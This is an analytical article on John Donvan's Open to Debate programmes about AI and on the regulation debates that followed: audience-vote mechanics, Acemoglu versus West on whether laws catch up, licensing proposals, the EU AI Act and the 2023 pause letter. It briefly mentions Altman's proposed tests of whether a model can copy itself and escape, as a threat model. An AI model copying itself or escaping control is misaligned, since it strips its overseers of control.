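# John Donvan's Open to Debate programmes on government regulation of AI

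## John Donvan, Open to Debate and its debates on AI

Open to Debate is an American non-profit that stages debates on public questions and distributes them by radio, podcast and video. The investor Robert Rosenkranz founded it in New York in 2006 as Intelligence Squared U.S., the American branch of a London debating company, and it took its present name in April 2023. John Donvan, a journalist who covered the White House for ABC News and was posted to Moscow, London, Jerusalem and Amman, has moderated its debates since 2008. More than 330 stations of NPR, the US public radio network, carry the weekly one-hour programme, according to Open to Debate's *About Us*.

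Since 2016 Donvan has moderated debates on artificial intelligence, some of them relevant to what governments should do about it. No episode has turned up whose motion (the statement or yes-or-no question being debated) is about regulating AI as a whole. Nor has one turned up on licensing, meaning official approval before a developer trains or releases certain models, on a pause in training the most capable models, or on open models, whose trained parameters anyone can run or alter. Those questions come up in debates on AI's harms, chatbots and the export of computer chips. Donvan questions both sides as moderator, so the positions argued are the debaters' and not his.

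### Aims and formats

Donvan described the purpose of the programme in a 2026 radio interview, WNYC's *Featuring 'Open to Debate'*. He said Rosenkranz thought public life had become too polarised and wanted people to hear that their opponents had good-faith reasons for their views, with changing minds a secondary aim. Donvan also claimed that debaters facing an opponent "have to bring reality" or lose. Researchers have used the programme's records to study what wins votes.

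In the classic Oxford-style format, two teams, usually of two people each, debate a fixed motion. *Conversational Flow in Oxford-style Debates* (Zhang, Kumar and colleagues, 2016) describes seven-minute opening statements, about half an hour of questions and exchanges, and two-minute closing statements. In a looser format, "Agree to Disagree", one guest debates another in a conversation that Donvan leads. He used it in September 2022 for a debate between the economist Daron Acemoglu and Darrell West of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank. Open to Debate (2022) published the transcript.

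Donvan moderates fairly strictly. At the 2016 AI debate he told the audience to keep questions under thirty seconds, to make sure they were actually questions, and to applaud but not boo. After the opening statements he summarised both cases before questioning either team.

### The AI debates

The table lists the debates on AI that Donvan moderated, together with one on dating that he named to WNYC but did not moderate.

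| Date | Motion | Arguing for, or yes | Arguing against, or no | Audience vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 March 2016 | Don't Trust the Promise of Artificial Intelligence | Andrew Keen, Jaron Lanier | James Hughes, Martine Rothblatt | For: 30% to 59%. Against: 41% to 30% |
| 2 September 2022 | Will artificial intelligence do more harm than good? | Daron Acemoglu | Darrell West | No result found |
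| 2023 | On the harms of ChatGPT | Discussed in its own section below | Discussed in its own section below | No result found |
| 14 May 2025 | Can the U.S. Outpace China in AI Through Chip Controls? | Lindsay Gorman, Will Hurd | Paul Triolo, Susan Thornton | No result found |
| 10 June 2025 | Could Dating an AI Be Better Than Dating a Human? (moderator: Nayeema Raza) | Thao Ha | Justin Garcia | No result found |
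| 15 September 2025 | Wartime Kill Switch: Human or AI? | For "human": Elliot Ackerman, Laura Walker McDonald | For "AI": Michael Horowitz, Jack Shanahan | No result found |
| 25 February 2026 | Will AI Make Work Obsolete? | Andrew Yang, Simon Johnson | Chris Hughes, Rumman Chowdhury | Closing poll only: yes 21%, no 62% |
| 16 April 2026 (broadcast) | Will the AI Bubble Burst? | Ryan Cummings | Magnus Grimeland | No result found |

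Another debate, "Automation Will Crash Democracy", appears in *Do The Dangers Of Artificial Intelligence Outweigh Its Blessings?*, Open to Debate's round-up of its AI programmes. In the debate, held in spring 2018, the political analysts Ian Bremmer and Yascha Mounk argued that workers displaced by machines would lose faith in government and turn to authoritarians. The table omits this debate because its moderator has not been confirmed.

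Only one of these motions is directly about a government measure. The 2025 debate listed in WNYC's *Can the U.S. Outpace China in AI Through Chip Controls?* (2025) is about whether export controls, government limits on selling advanced chips abroad, can achieve what Washington wants. The weapons debate also concerns government, but as a user of AI. Open to Debate's *Wartime Kill Switch* (2025) presents a choice between weapons that a human always pilots remotely and weapons that carry out a mission alone once a human has activated them. The motions on jobs and on the investment bubble are about predictions. The 2022 and 2023 motions are about harm, and regulation comes up in those debates as a possible remedy.

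Many of the results are missing partly because the programme stopped voting for a time. Donvan told WNYC that the organisation tried going without votes during the pandemic, when it had no live audience. It later brought voting back because competing for votes gave the events more energy and the organisation liked the data. He did not say when voting resumed. The experiment may explain the missing results for 2022 and 2023, but it probably does not explain the one for the chip debate, which took place in a hall in Baltimore in 2025.

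### The 2016 debate

The one AI debate with a complete result took place at the 92nd Street Y, a cultural centre in New York, in the week that Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo was beating the Go champion Lee Sedol. In Open to Debate's transcript, the two teams disagree less about the technology than the motion suggests. The real subject was the question in Scientific American's headline, *Is Artificial Intelligence Being Oversold?*

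Lanier, a computer scientist at Microsoft Research, objected to the way people describe AI algorithms, not to the algorithms themselves, which he said he built. He argued that because engineers cannot define "intelligent", no one can test a claim to have built something intelligent; they can measure only how well the machine works. If a drone kills the wrong people, it makes no practical difference whether a clever algorithm chose badly or the drone malfunctioned, and in his view calling the machine a mind only lets its makers avoid responsibility. He also argued on economic grounds that translation software draws on examples from millions of human translators who do not know they are contributing, and that presenting it as a free-standing artificial translator hides their work. Lanier wanted them paid, and thought that much technological unemployment would then be unnecessary.

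Keen, a writer and internet entrepreneur, asked who would own the machines. He argued that Google, Facebook and Amazon were investing heavily in AI and that their concern was profit and monopoly. He also argued that society had not thought through what would happen to professional work.

Rothblatt, the founder of Sirius Satellite Radio, argued against them that engineers could replicate what a mind does without copying the brain, as an aeroplane flies without copying a bird. She expected people to weed out hostile AI much as they refuse to buy cars whose brakes fail. Hughes, a sociologist, presented AI as an extension of human reason. He argued that politics would determine whether it served free societies or police states, and that pessimism in the democracies would not restrain China or North Korea.

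Government was mostly a side topic. Hughes said that AI would not tax the rich or create a universal basic income, since those were decisions for citizens. Keen replied in his closing statement that no government would have the money or the will to support people who did not work. Donvan raised the prospect of machines turning on humanity, citing Elon Musk's remark about "summoning the demon", because Keen's side had left it out. Keen called it absurd to expect conscious robots within five or ten years, though he would not say it was impossible. Hughes also considered a catastrophe remote, and said that the ways to prepare were already familiar from cyber-security: resilient systems, the ability to switch off parts of the internet, and "political, and security, and criminal sanctions", which he did not specify but said governments could adopt at once.

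### How a vote picks a winner

Audience members vote for, against or undecided before the debate and again after it. The winner is the side with the larger swing, the change in its share of the vote in percentage points. In 2016 Lanier and Keen's share rose 29 points, from 30% to 59%, while Hughes and Rothblatt's fell 11 points, from 41% to 30%. The undecided share fell from 29% to 11%. Lanier and Keen won by 40 points, a wide margin for this programme. Zhang and colleagues studied 108 of its debates held between 2006 and 2015 and found that the two swings were less than ten points apart in 30% of them.

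The rule is meant to cancel out the audience's prior views. It also means that a side most of the audience rejects can win, since a team that rises from 10% to 25% beats one that stays at 60%. For the same reason, the published figures don't show who won the 2026 jobs debate. Politico's *Playbook PM* reported 62% for "no" and 21% for "yes" in a poll at the end, but "no" could still have lost if it had started at 70%.

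In Open to Debate's *How to Win at Intelligence Squared US* (2022), the political scientist Lee Drutman excluded undecided voters, calculated each side's share of the remaining votes, and found an average shift of 10.3 points towards the winner. By the same measure, support for the motion in the 2016 debate rose 24 points, from 42% to 66%, more than twice the average shift.

One attendee, writing on the website of the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), doubted that the arguments explained the whole change in the vote. The attendee recalled that the negative in "Don't Trust" had confused people. Some may have pressed "against" at the start, thinking that this was a vote against AI, and corrected themselves at the end. Voters could also have gamed the result by starting on the side they opposed, the account adds. The website has a tie to the losing team, since Hughes was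 the institute's executive director, and there is no count of confused or tactical voters. The worry about wording is still fair, because Donvan himself warned the audience about the negative before both votes, and every corrected mistake would count as a changed mind.

Unlike the audience in the hall, online voters opposed the motion, by 87 votes to 57, according to Louise Matsakis's Vice report, *How to Turn People Cynical About Artificial Intelligence*. The online poll had only 144 votes and no opening figure for comparison, so it cannot overturn the result in the hall. But it makes it hard to treat the 59% as the opinion of anyone beyond that audience.

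### The claim that a third change their minds

Open to Debate emphasises its audience data. When it changed its name in 2023, it announced that an average of 32% of the audience had changed their minds "from one side to the other" after a debate. WJCT's station page, *Open to Debate*, gives the same figure for audience members who shift their views. Donvan was more careful on WNYC, saying that much of the time "up to a third" changed their minds.

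The claim that an average of 32% of the audience switch sides is much stronger than the claim that up to a third change their vote, which might include undecided people making up their minds. Drutman's 10.3 points is a net figure, so it can be consistent with 32% switching. If, in an audience of 100 people who all hold a view, 21 switch to the winning side and 11 switch away from it, then 32 have switched and the winner's share has risen by 10 points.

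Before-and-after totals cannot show whether that happens, as the 2016 debate illustrates. All of the undecided 29% could have come to support the motion while 11% of the audience moved from "against" to "undecided", with nobody crossing from one side to the other. The totals would be the same if 11% had crossed directly and 18% had come from the undecided. At least one person did cross, since Matsakis wrote that she had arrived opposed to the motion and changed her vote. Checking the 32% requires records of how each person voted both times. The programme may well have them, since *Winning a Debate*, an independent analysis of its results, notes that it has measured more than the change in each side's support. Until someone checks the claim against those records, it is plausible that about a third gave a different answer the second time, but the claim that a third switched sides rests on the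 organisation's word.

Matsakis described the 2016 audience as largely white and middle-aged. Drutman, writing for Open to Debate about 119 debates, called the sample small, unrepresentative and self-selected. He also found that opinion moved more on science and technology than on politics and economics, so a large swing on an AI motion is partly to be expected. Newer votes include people outside the hall but are no more representative. For a 2026 debate on capitalism, the programme invited podcast listeners to vote through an open link after listening.

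It is unknown how long the changes last, because the second vote comes minutes after the closing statements and there is no known follow-up survey of these audiences.

### What wins, and what a win says about policy

Research gives limited support to Donvan's remark that debaters must bring reality or lose. Zhang and colleagues found that eventual winners took up more of the points their opponents introduced during the discussion than losers did, usually to challenge them. A model based on such patterns picked the winner up to 65% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. But answering the other team takes debating skill as well as having something to say.

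Wang, Beauchamp and colleagues (2017), in *Winning on the Merits*, tried to separate substance from delivery in 118 of the programme's debates. A model using only features of language, such as questions, pronouns and emotional words, predicted 66% of winners. Adding an estimate of how strong each topic was for each side raised that to 74%. Winners also spent somewhat more of their arguments on strong topics, 59.5% against 54.5% for losers. Content therefore matters, but the model infers a topic's strength largely from its association with winning. "Strong" therefore means persuasive to this audience, and a persuasive argument can rest on a false premise. The researchers caution that the speakers and audiences are more educated than those at most public debates, so results elsewhere may differ.

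The votes are also hard to apply to policy because a motion is seldom a proposal. Someone who left the 92nd Street Y wanting strict rules for AI companies could have voted for the motion because they shared Keen's distrust of Google, or against it because they agreed with Hughes that democratic politics could steer the technology. Both votes were reasonable, so the 29-point swing does not show whether the audience wanted such rules. Even in a vote on an actual law, the audience would have nothing at stake. Lawmakers and their staff, as Drutman observed for Open to Debate, face pressures and obligations that an anonymous voter in an auditorium does not.

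## Whether laws catch up with AI: Acemoglu against West, 2022

The 2022 debate on whether AI will do more harm than good goes further into policy than the 2016 one. Acemoglu, who teaches at MIT, said yes, and West, then director of governance studies at Brookings, said no. Both wanted more regulation and thought technology companies had too much data and power, but they disagreed about whether anyone could count on that regulation arriving.

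### Acemoglu's case

Acemoglu gave a conditional yes, saying that AI would do more harm than good "on its current path". He argued that a new technology arrives amid existing conflicts between companies, governments, workers and citizens, so it matters who decides how it develops. In Open to Debate's transcript, he sets aside human-level machines and describes AI as collecting a lot of data and building algorithms on it. He said its real uses were online advertising, surveillance and automation. Control of data brings power, and the organisations that controlled it, such as large corporations and the Chinese government, were already powerful. He expected all three uses to deepen inequality unless someone took measures to prevent it.

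Acemoglu called automation the complicated case, because it has gone on for at least 250 years. Research by him and others had found that it was a major source of inequality and stagnant wages in the US over the previous four decades, mostly before AI. Firms gave factory workers' tasks to robots and office workers' tasks to software, and incomes fell for the groups who specialised in those tasks. He did not think technology had to work this way. Factory and clerical jobs drove wage growth from the 1940s to the 1960s, he said, because employers were then expanding what those workers could do.

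West had offered mobile phones as an example of technology helping the poor, since they let farmers and fishers in developing countries sell beyond their local market. Acemoglu called the example brilliant and used it to support his own argument. He traced it to the economist Rob Jensen's work on fishermen in Kerala, India, and pointed out that the phones had given the fishermen better information and new things to do with it, without automating anything. He complained that firms were putting too much AI into replacing workers and too little into tools like that.

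He blamed the advertising business model for damaging democracy. Facebook and YouTube earn more when people stay engaged, and sensational or extreme material keeps them engaged. He said the algorithms are simple but work well with enough data on how individuals react, and that they erode the trust and compromise that self-government needs.

He also disputed the history behind West's optimism. Medieval Europe had many new farming technologies, but in most cases they did not improve peasants' lives. For several hundred years, lords and religious authorities held monopolies on the improved mills, charged exorbitant prices and barred people from using their own hand mills. The machines of the British Industrial Revolution, mostly in textiles at first, brought lower wages, longer working days and worse conditions in factories and cities, and by his account more than a century passed before things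 began to improve. That figure is high, as many economic historians date the sustained rise in British wages from around the 1830s or 1840s, some seventy years after the first spinning machines, though even that delay is longer than a working life.

### West's case

West agreed that companies had misused data and that AI had brought racial bias and inequality, but he blamed policy. He said the US had for decades taken a libertarian stance on technology and left the major decisions to private companies. The printing press, television and the car had also caused problems, and people had brought them under control with laws. Cars were dangerous until seat belts, airbags and other safety measures reduced the death rate.

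His best argument was that rules made in one large market spread to others. California had passed a law restricting what technology companies could do with personal data (he did not name it, but the California Consumer Privacy Act of 2018 fits). He argued that California is so large that companies cannot build one AI for it and another for Utah or Nevada, so they have to improve the product for everyone. He thought European privacy rules had the same effect. If he was right, supporters of regulation need to win only in a few large markets, not in Congress. He also pointed to cities that had begun to regulate Airbnb rentals and to new rules for gig work. He said a "tech-lash" was turning public opinion into public policy.

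West made a similar argument about inequality. When Donvan asked whether AI was already an engine of inequality, West said it was, but that taxes and weak social programmes were a bigger cause. He said some very large technology companies paid only 5 to 10% in corporate tax. American incomes, he said, were very unequal from the 1920s to the late 1940s and then became more equal until the 1970s, which he credited to public investment, tax changes, Social Security and unemployment insurance. Inequality had since risen as tax policy changed, and West argued that policy could reduce it again.

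West warned against "tech determinism", by which he meant blaming technology for problems with other causes. He said it makes people feel powerless when they can control the technology. Acemoglu answered that he was blaming business models, which people can change, though with great difficulty.

Two of West's own points count against his optimism. His example of the car shows that law can work, but slowly. US federal rules did not require seat belts in new cars until 1968, sixty years after the Model T went on sale. In discussing democracy, West also said that voter suppression, gerrymandering and the Electoral College had left American institutions "rigged against majority public opinion". If so, it is hard to see why a public backlash against technology would reliably become law. Neither Acemoglu nor Donvan raised this with him.

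### How Donvan found the disagreement

After the opening statements, Donvan observed that both men saw harm in AI and wanted measures against it. He heard them differ about the present, which West seemed to find much more promising. He asked Acemoglu why he could not share West's optimism.

"You've nailed the key point of disagreement," Acemoglu replied. He said that West, like many economists and social scientists, believed societies automatically adjust their policies and institutions until they bring a new technology under control. In Acemoglu's own reading of history, adjustment is haphazard, often takes major political change, and sometimes fails. He added that taking adjustment for granted is itself dangerous, because it makes AI more likely to stay on its current path.

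West said he did not believe in an automatic mechanism either. He believed that people could choose different policies and had started to. Both men now held that law can control a technology and that someone has to fight for it, so their remaining disagreement was mostly about what American politics would produce. Asked where things would be in twenty years, Acemoglu said he hoped for systemic change but did not think it likely. West gave no date for the laws, but he predicted that self-driving cars would become much more common within ten to twenty years, starting with taxis and trucks, and would cut the 44,000 deaths a year on American roads.

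Donvan mostly used his other questions to press for detail. When Acemoglu offered manufacturing as his example of automation, Donvan called it the easiest one and asked about people who felt safe in their jobs, which led to the discussion of clerical workers. He also read out an Anthropic model's answer to the debate's question, which predicted a net benefit as long as people dealt with the risks. Acemoglu asked whether West had written it, and West said it was exactly his view.

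Donvan pressed his guests less on the idea of machines escaping human control. He introduced it as science fiction and guessed, correctly, that neither guest took it seriously. West said it might be worth worrying about in 500 years. Acemoglu saw no feasible path to superintelligence and said that talk of it distracts people from AI's real problems "in two ways", but Donvan closed the discussion before Acemoglu had explained either. Rules for the most capable models therefore never came up.

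### What each asked governments to do

West proposed more measures than Acemoglu. He wanted governments to tax technology companies properly, regulate their use of data, support people who lose work to automation, and pay for retraining at 30, 40, 50 and 60. He gave more detail in Brookings' *Ways to help workers suffering from AI-related job losses* (2025), including tax credits for firms that retrain the staff they lay off, tax-deferred accounts that workers can spend on training, health insurance that workers keep when they change jobs, and looser licensing for occupations where safety is not at stake.

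Acemoglu was vaguer in the debate. He mentioned redistribution and data governance, but mainly he wanted to change what companies build and how they make money from it. *Harms of AI*, the paper behind his case, argues that society needs proper regulation to get AI's full benefits, according to *The promises and risks of artificial intelligence* (Brookings, 2021), the announcement of a talk he gave at West's institution. He has since become more specific. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Nobel laureate Daron Acemoglu says AI and liberal democracy share the same crisis*, reports that Acemoglu's new book calls for support for AI tools that make workers more effective, a rethink of how the tax system treats capital gains and wages, limits on the dominance of large technology firms, and a stronger safety net. In an interview transcribed by The Singju Post (2026), he and his MIT colleague David Autor also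 discussed property rights in data and wage insurance, which pays displaced workers part of the difference when a new job pays less.

Most of West's programme helps people after a firm has automated their work. Acemoglu also wants to influence which tools firms develop, which is more ambitious and easier to attack. *The Mirage of “Pro-Worker AI” via Public Policy* (2026), a post from the free-market think tank AEI, takes up the economist Joshua Gans's criticism of a plan by Acemoglu, Autor and Simon Johnson to steer AI towards helping workers. It argues that a technology's effects on jobs come from millions of business decisions and are too unpredictable for Washington to plan. This is a serious objection to officials choosing between AI tools, but a much weaker one to changing how capital and wages are taxed, because that does not require anyone to predict which tools will help.

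### Jobs and pay since the debate

Call centres are a good place to look for the effects that Acemoglu feared, because chatbots can do much of the work. *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking*, published in October 2026 by the workforce data company Revelio Labs, puts worldwide headcount 5.3% below its December 2023 peak. Headcount had fallen year on year in each of the last eight quarters, most steeply in the latest, after 62 quarters without a year-on-year fall.

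The decline coincided with the spread of AI chatbots, but that does not prove chatbots caused it. Revelio Labs' comparison with other office work is stronger evidence. In middle-income countries, call centre employment followed the same trend as other office and administrative jobs until ChatGPT appeared. It then stalled or shrank while other white-collar employment kept growing, so a general slump in office hiring cannot explain the decline.

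Other sources report growth. The Philippine outsourcing industry employed about 1.9 million people in 2025 and was still expanding, according to The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026). Rogelberg writes in *The AI boom hasn’t stopped U.S. companies from hiring cheap offshore labor* that overseas call centre employment is still rising fast, and quotes Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, as saying that AI is fuelling the industry's expansion. The sources may conflict partly because the Philippine total also includes information technology and other business services. Companies may also be moving calls from rich countries, where the decline began, to cheaper ones. Such moves cannot fully explain the conflict, because Revelio Labs found call centres stalling or shrinking in middle-income countries as well.

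Of the call centre workers in middle-income countries who changed jobs, half went into other customer service, sales or office work, usually for less pay. Only 10.8% moved into technical support, customer success, or software and data jobs, where median pay rose by 7 to 13%. Acemoglu's account of automation would predict the pay cuts, though one occupation cannot show how AI is affecting inequality across a whole economy. West could point out that the better jobs are growing and that retraining is meant to get people into them.

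Acemoglu has not claimed that the damage has arrived. He told Lichtenberg in August 2026 that there was little evidence of wide adoption beyond coding, and that employment in customer service had barely moved. A 5.3% fall is small enough to make that a fair description of the level of employment, but it misses the change of direction. West is also cautious. In Brookings' *How tech firms should address job concerns and skill development* (2026), he and Nicol Turner Lee expect gradual effects and complain that federal agencies lack public data on how fast firms adopt AI and how it changes hiring. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft donate to Brookings, which says they did not influence the article. Tawil argues in *The AI Labor Debate* (2026) that governments should start to act without waiting to learn whether AI will hollow out jobs, reshape them slowly or create new ones. Acemoglu's history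 supports that advice, since a government that waits for proof may add years to a slow adjustment.

### Whether the laws came

The public backlash that West relied on has arrived. Hendrix (2026), in *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast*, compared five national polls from 2026. Their questions differed, but in each poll a majority of adults, between 55% and 77%, said that AI was moving too fast or should slow down. The Trump administration nevertheless rejected calls for a slowdown.

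The federal government had already moved away from West's position. In Brookings' *The coming AI backlash will shape future regulation* (2025), he noted that Trump had repealed President Biden's executive order on AI and that Congress was considering a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI rules. The ban would have blocked the process he described in 2022, in which one large state raises the standard for the country. The Senate removed it that July. West still predicted a political backlash as abuses came to light, but in 2022 he had said that the backlash was already becoming policy.

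In *The Coming AI Backlash*, McGuire suggests why majority concern has had so little effect in Washington. AI is unpopular, but it does not appear in Gallup's tracking poll of the issues that matter most to Americans. He expects that to change as disruption affects people personally, and predicts that AI will be the most important issue of the 2028 presidential election. West's theory depends on a change like this happening quickly, since McGuire cites two studies that found the capabilities of leading models doubling about every four months. Acemoglu, who in 2022 described language models as parroting their training data, now says that anyone who still thinks so has their "head in the sand".

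States and towns have been quicker to respond. Brookings' *Data center moratoriums are not a substitute for oversight* (2026), also by Turner Lee and West, describes how they have advanced moratoriums on new data centres after residents complained. Public anger is turning into policy, as West said it would. But a moratorium controls where companies build, not how they use data or which workers they replace, and Turner Lee and West argue that it achieves little unless officials use the time to gather information and work with residents and industry. This kind of adjustment looks much like the haphazard process Acemoglu described.

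Help for workers, which both men wanted, has made less progress. Kornbluh and Rodney (2026), in *Milken-Harris Poll*, report that 80% of Americans want AI workforce programmes now and argue that Washington has not delivered them. Broadband Breakfast's *How to Prepare Workers for Artificial Intelligence Disruption as Safety Nets Erode* (2026) covers a July 2026 discussion in which panellists disagreed about how urgent the threat to jobs was but agreed that governments were weakening the public systems meant to cushion it. West had called for retraining in the debate and in an earlier book, and in July 2026 he and Turner Lee were still asking who would pay for it. Four years is too short to refute West, who set no deadline, and Acemoglu never said that adjustment was impossible, but events in Washington have so far gone more as Acemoglu expected.

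## The 2023 ChatGPT debate and the rules that followed

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, three months after Acemoglu and West's debate. Donvan then hosted a debate on the question "Will ChatGPT do more harm than good?", which Open to Debate (2023) published on 24 February. Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor of psychology and neural science at New York University who had founded a machine-learning company, argued that it would, while Keith Teare, an entrepreneur who runs SignalRank, disagreed.

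Marcus also took part in a debate that Donvan moderated in Baltimore on 27 October 2026, according to Open to Debate's programme notes. It is unclear whether the motion was about regulating AI. If it was, this would be the only such episode found.

### Marcus against Teare

No official transcript of Open to Debate's *Will ChatGPT Do More Harm Than Good?* (2023) has turned up. The fullest written record is a viewer's transcript of about two minutes, posted under the video. It covers an exchange about Marcus's claim that ChatGPT threatens democracy.

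Donvan put the claim to Teare, who compared it to calling people with right-wing views a threat to democracy. Teare said that people who make either claim assume democracy cannot cope with a wide range of opinion, including conspiracy theories and lies. As an example, he cited an internet theory that he had been a left-wing student and had spent his career since working for a revolution. He argued that such lies exist with or without ChatGPT, and he blamed people rather than the software because ChatGPT draws on what people have written.

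Donvan then reminded Teare of Marcus's opening statement that ChatGPT writes in a calm, logical and authoritative voice, so people may feel no need to check what it tells them. Teare agreed. He said he wouldn't use it for news analysis or for an essay on Hobbes and Locke, but he thought people were clever enough to tell its good uses from its bad ones.

That concession weakens Teare's case more than he seemed to notice. If the voice makes people trust the answers, they will have trouble telling when they shouldn't. In June 2023 a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 over a brief that cited court decisions ChatGPT had invented. One of the lawyers had practised for thirty years, and he had asked ChatGPT whether a case was real. The other side's lawyers caught the mistake, which Teare could cite as the sort of resilience he had in mind. But opposing lawyers have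 every reason to check a brief, while most people reading a chatbot's answer have no opponent to check it.

His example also leaves out volume. One more lie about Keith Teare changes little, but thousands of machine-generated versions of it might have a larger effect. Marcus had argued in Scientific American two months earlier that language models make disinformation cheap. He wrote that Russian troll farms spent over a million dollars a month during the 2016 US election, while a custom-trained language model cost less than $500,000.

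Neither man mentions government in the exchange that the viewer recorded. Marcus set out his proposals elsewhere, starting within weeks of the broadcast. OpenAI released a stronger model, GPT-4, on 14 March 2023. Later that month an open letter called for a pause, and on 16 May Marcus testified to the Senate. President Biden signed an executive order on AI on 30 October, and European negotiators agreed on the EU's AI Act in December. There is no evidence that the earlier debate influenced any of these events. The European Commission had proposed the AI Act in April 2021, before ChatGPT existed.

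### Licensing

Marcus appeared before the Senate subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law with Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and Christina Montgomery of IBM. Senator John Kennedy asked each witness which rules they would write if it were up to them. Emerson Collective's 2023 podcast *Technically Optimistic* opens with clips of the hearing to introduce its question of who has the power to regulate AI.

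Altman proposed a new agency that would license any AI effort above a certain scale of capabilities and could revoke the licence. He also wanted safety standards, including tests of whether a model can copy itself and escape, and audits by independent experts. Marcus proposed a safety review before wide release, like the US Food and Drug Administration's review of medicines, and an agency that would monitor products afterwards and could recall them.

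The two plans would apply at different times. Altman's licence would cover a company's work on a powerful model, possibly before the model exists. Marcus's review would come when the company wants to release the model to the public. A review at release is easier to carry out because there is a model to test, but it would miss anything that goes wrong inside the company before then, such as a theft of the model or the escape that Altman's tests were meant to catch.

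Montgomery opposed a new agency. IBM wanted governments to regulate uses of AI according to their risk, with strict rules for a hiring tool, for example, and light ones for a chatbot that recommends restaurants. One advantage is that regulators already know what harm in hiring looks like. The approach works less well for a general-purpose model, because its developer can't list its uses in advance.

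Licensing can also protect the companies that already hold licences. Marcus himself raised this risk at the hearing, warning of rules that do little except burden small companies until only big ones can comply. Altman proposed setting the threshold high enough to spare small companies and researchers. Senator Josh Hawley, who expected companies to capture any agency, suggested letting people sue AI developers instead. Marcus thought lawsuits would be too slow to address many of the harms that concerned him.

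The comparison to medicines is also difficult because a drug trial tests a stated effect on a defined group of patients, and no equivalent trial exists for a product that writes code, gives legal advice and keeps lonely people company. Reviewers could still test for a short list of severe dangers, such as help with making a biological weapon. A licence based on those tests would certify much less than the public might assume, and it would do nothing about the invented facts that Marcus had complained about to Donvan.

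Altman's support for licensing did not last. Undark (2025) quotes him telling Senator Ted Cruz that requiring prior approval for AI "would be disastrous", and its hosts recall that he had seemed far more open to regulation a few years earlier. Even in 2023, his position varied with the audience. In June of that year, Time reported that OpenAI had lobbied European officials not to treat its general-purpose models as high-risk.

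### What Washington and Brussels required

The executive order and the AI Act both required developers of the largest AI models to give officials information, but neither set up licensing for models. Both defined "largest" by the total number of arithmetic operations used in training.

| | US executive order | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Date | Signed 30 October 2023 | Agreed December 2023, in force from 1 August 2024 |
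| Threshold | 10²⁶ operations, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences | 10²⁵ operations |
| Duties above the threshold | Report training activity, security measures and safety-test results to the government | Notify the Commission, test the model, reduce serious risks, report incidents, protect the model from theft |
| Government approval before release | Not required | Not required |
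| Open models | No exemption from reporting | Exempt from some documentation, but only below the threshold |
| Position in late 2026 | Revoked on 20 January 2025 | Duties for general-purpose models apply since August 2025 |

Officials like thresholds based on computing power because a company can work out how much it will use before it starts training, whereas nobody can measure a model's abilities until it exists. But abilities also depend on data and technique. As techniques improve, a fixed threshold exempts models that would have counted as the most dangerous a few years earlier.

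The American order relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president demand information from industry. That allowed Biden to act without Congress and President Trump to undo the order on his first day back in office. The Commerce Department had proposed a rule in September 2024 requiring quarterly reports from developers, but had not finished it by then.

The AI Act has lasted longer and gives regulators stronger powers. From August 2026 the Commission can fine the provider of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also restrict a model or order its withdrawal from the market, which is close to the recall power that Marcus wanted. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the rules for high-risk uses such as hiring and credit scoring from August 2026 to December 2027 at the latest, and the rules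 for AI built into regulated products to August 2028. The proposal did not change the starting date for general-purpose models.

Congress has since returned to the idea of licensing. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, December 2026) describes three proposals, none of which was law on 4 December. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models, while leaving stronger state laws in place. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act comes closest to what Marcus asked for in 2023, because developers would need approval before releasing an advanced model. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would put government evaluators inside AI companies. It would also make developers liable when their models harm third parties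 through unintended actions, which was part of Hawley's idea.

All three bills would go further than Biden's order, which let the government learn that a model had failed a safety test but gave it no new power to stop the release. The MONITOR Act would also require prior approval, so officials would no longer have to find a danger in time to block it. But a slow or understaffed office would then delay every model awaiting approval. Developers will object to that delay, while supporters will see it as the reason for the rule.

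### The call for a pause

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks, published the open letter in March 2023. The letter asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed it, including Marcus and the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. GBH's *Beauty or The Beast* (2023), a public forum in which Marcus took part that April, quotes the letter's warning that systems with "human-competitive intelligence can pose profound risks to society and humanity."

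The signatories asked for a pause that others could verify, and wanted governments to impose one if the companies would not agree quickly. They wanted laboratories to use the time to agree on safety procedures that outside experts would audit. Their main argument was that a company cannot safely slow down alone if it believes its rivals are rushing, so everyone has to stop together.

By then Marcus had argued on at least two programmes, the second being Munk Debates' *ChatGPT Debate* (2023), that ChatGPT would do more harm than good. That belief does not by itself support a pause in training, because his complaints to Donvan were about a product already in use, and stopping work on its successor would not have changed it. The letter makes more sense as a response to what the next models might do.

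At the Senate hearing, Altman said that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and had no plans to start in the next six months, but he thought the letter took the wrong approach. He preferred audits and safety standards that a model must pass, and was not sure what everyone would do after a six-month pause. That is a good objection to a pause defined only by its end date, but a weaker one to a pause that ends when developers meet agreed conditions.

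Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two other researchers argued that the letter dwelt on imagined future minds and neglected people whom AI companies were already harming, for instance through exploited labour and biased systems. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that advanced AI could kill everyone, wrote in Time that a six-month pause was far too short.

The companies did not stop. In May 2023 Google announced that it was training its next model, Gemini. Elon Musk, who had signed the letter, launched his own AI company in July and released a chatbot in November. His decision somewhat supports the letter's argument about competition, since even a signatory apparently preferred to compete. Neither Biden's order nor the AI Act imposed a pause.

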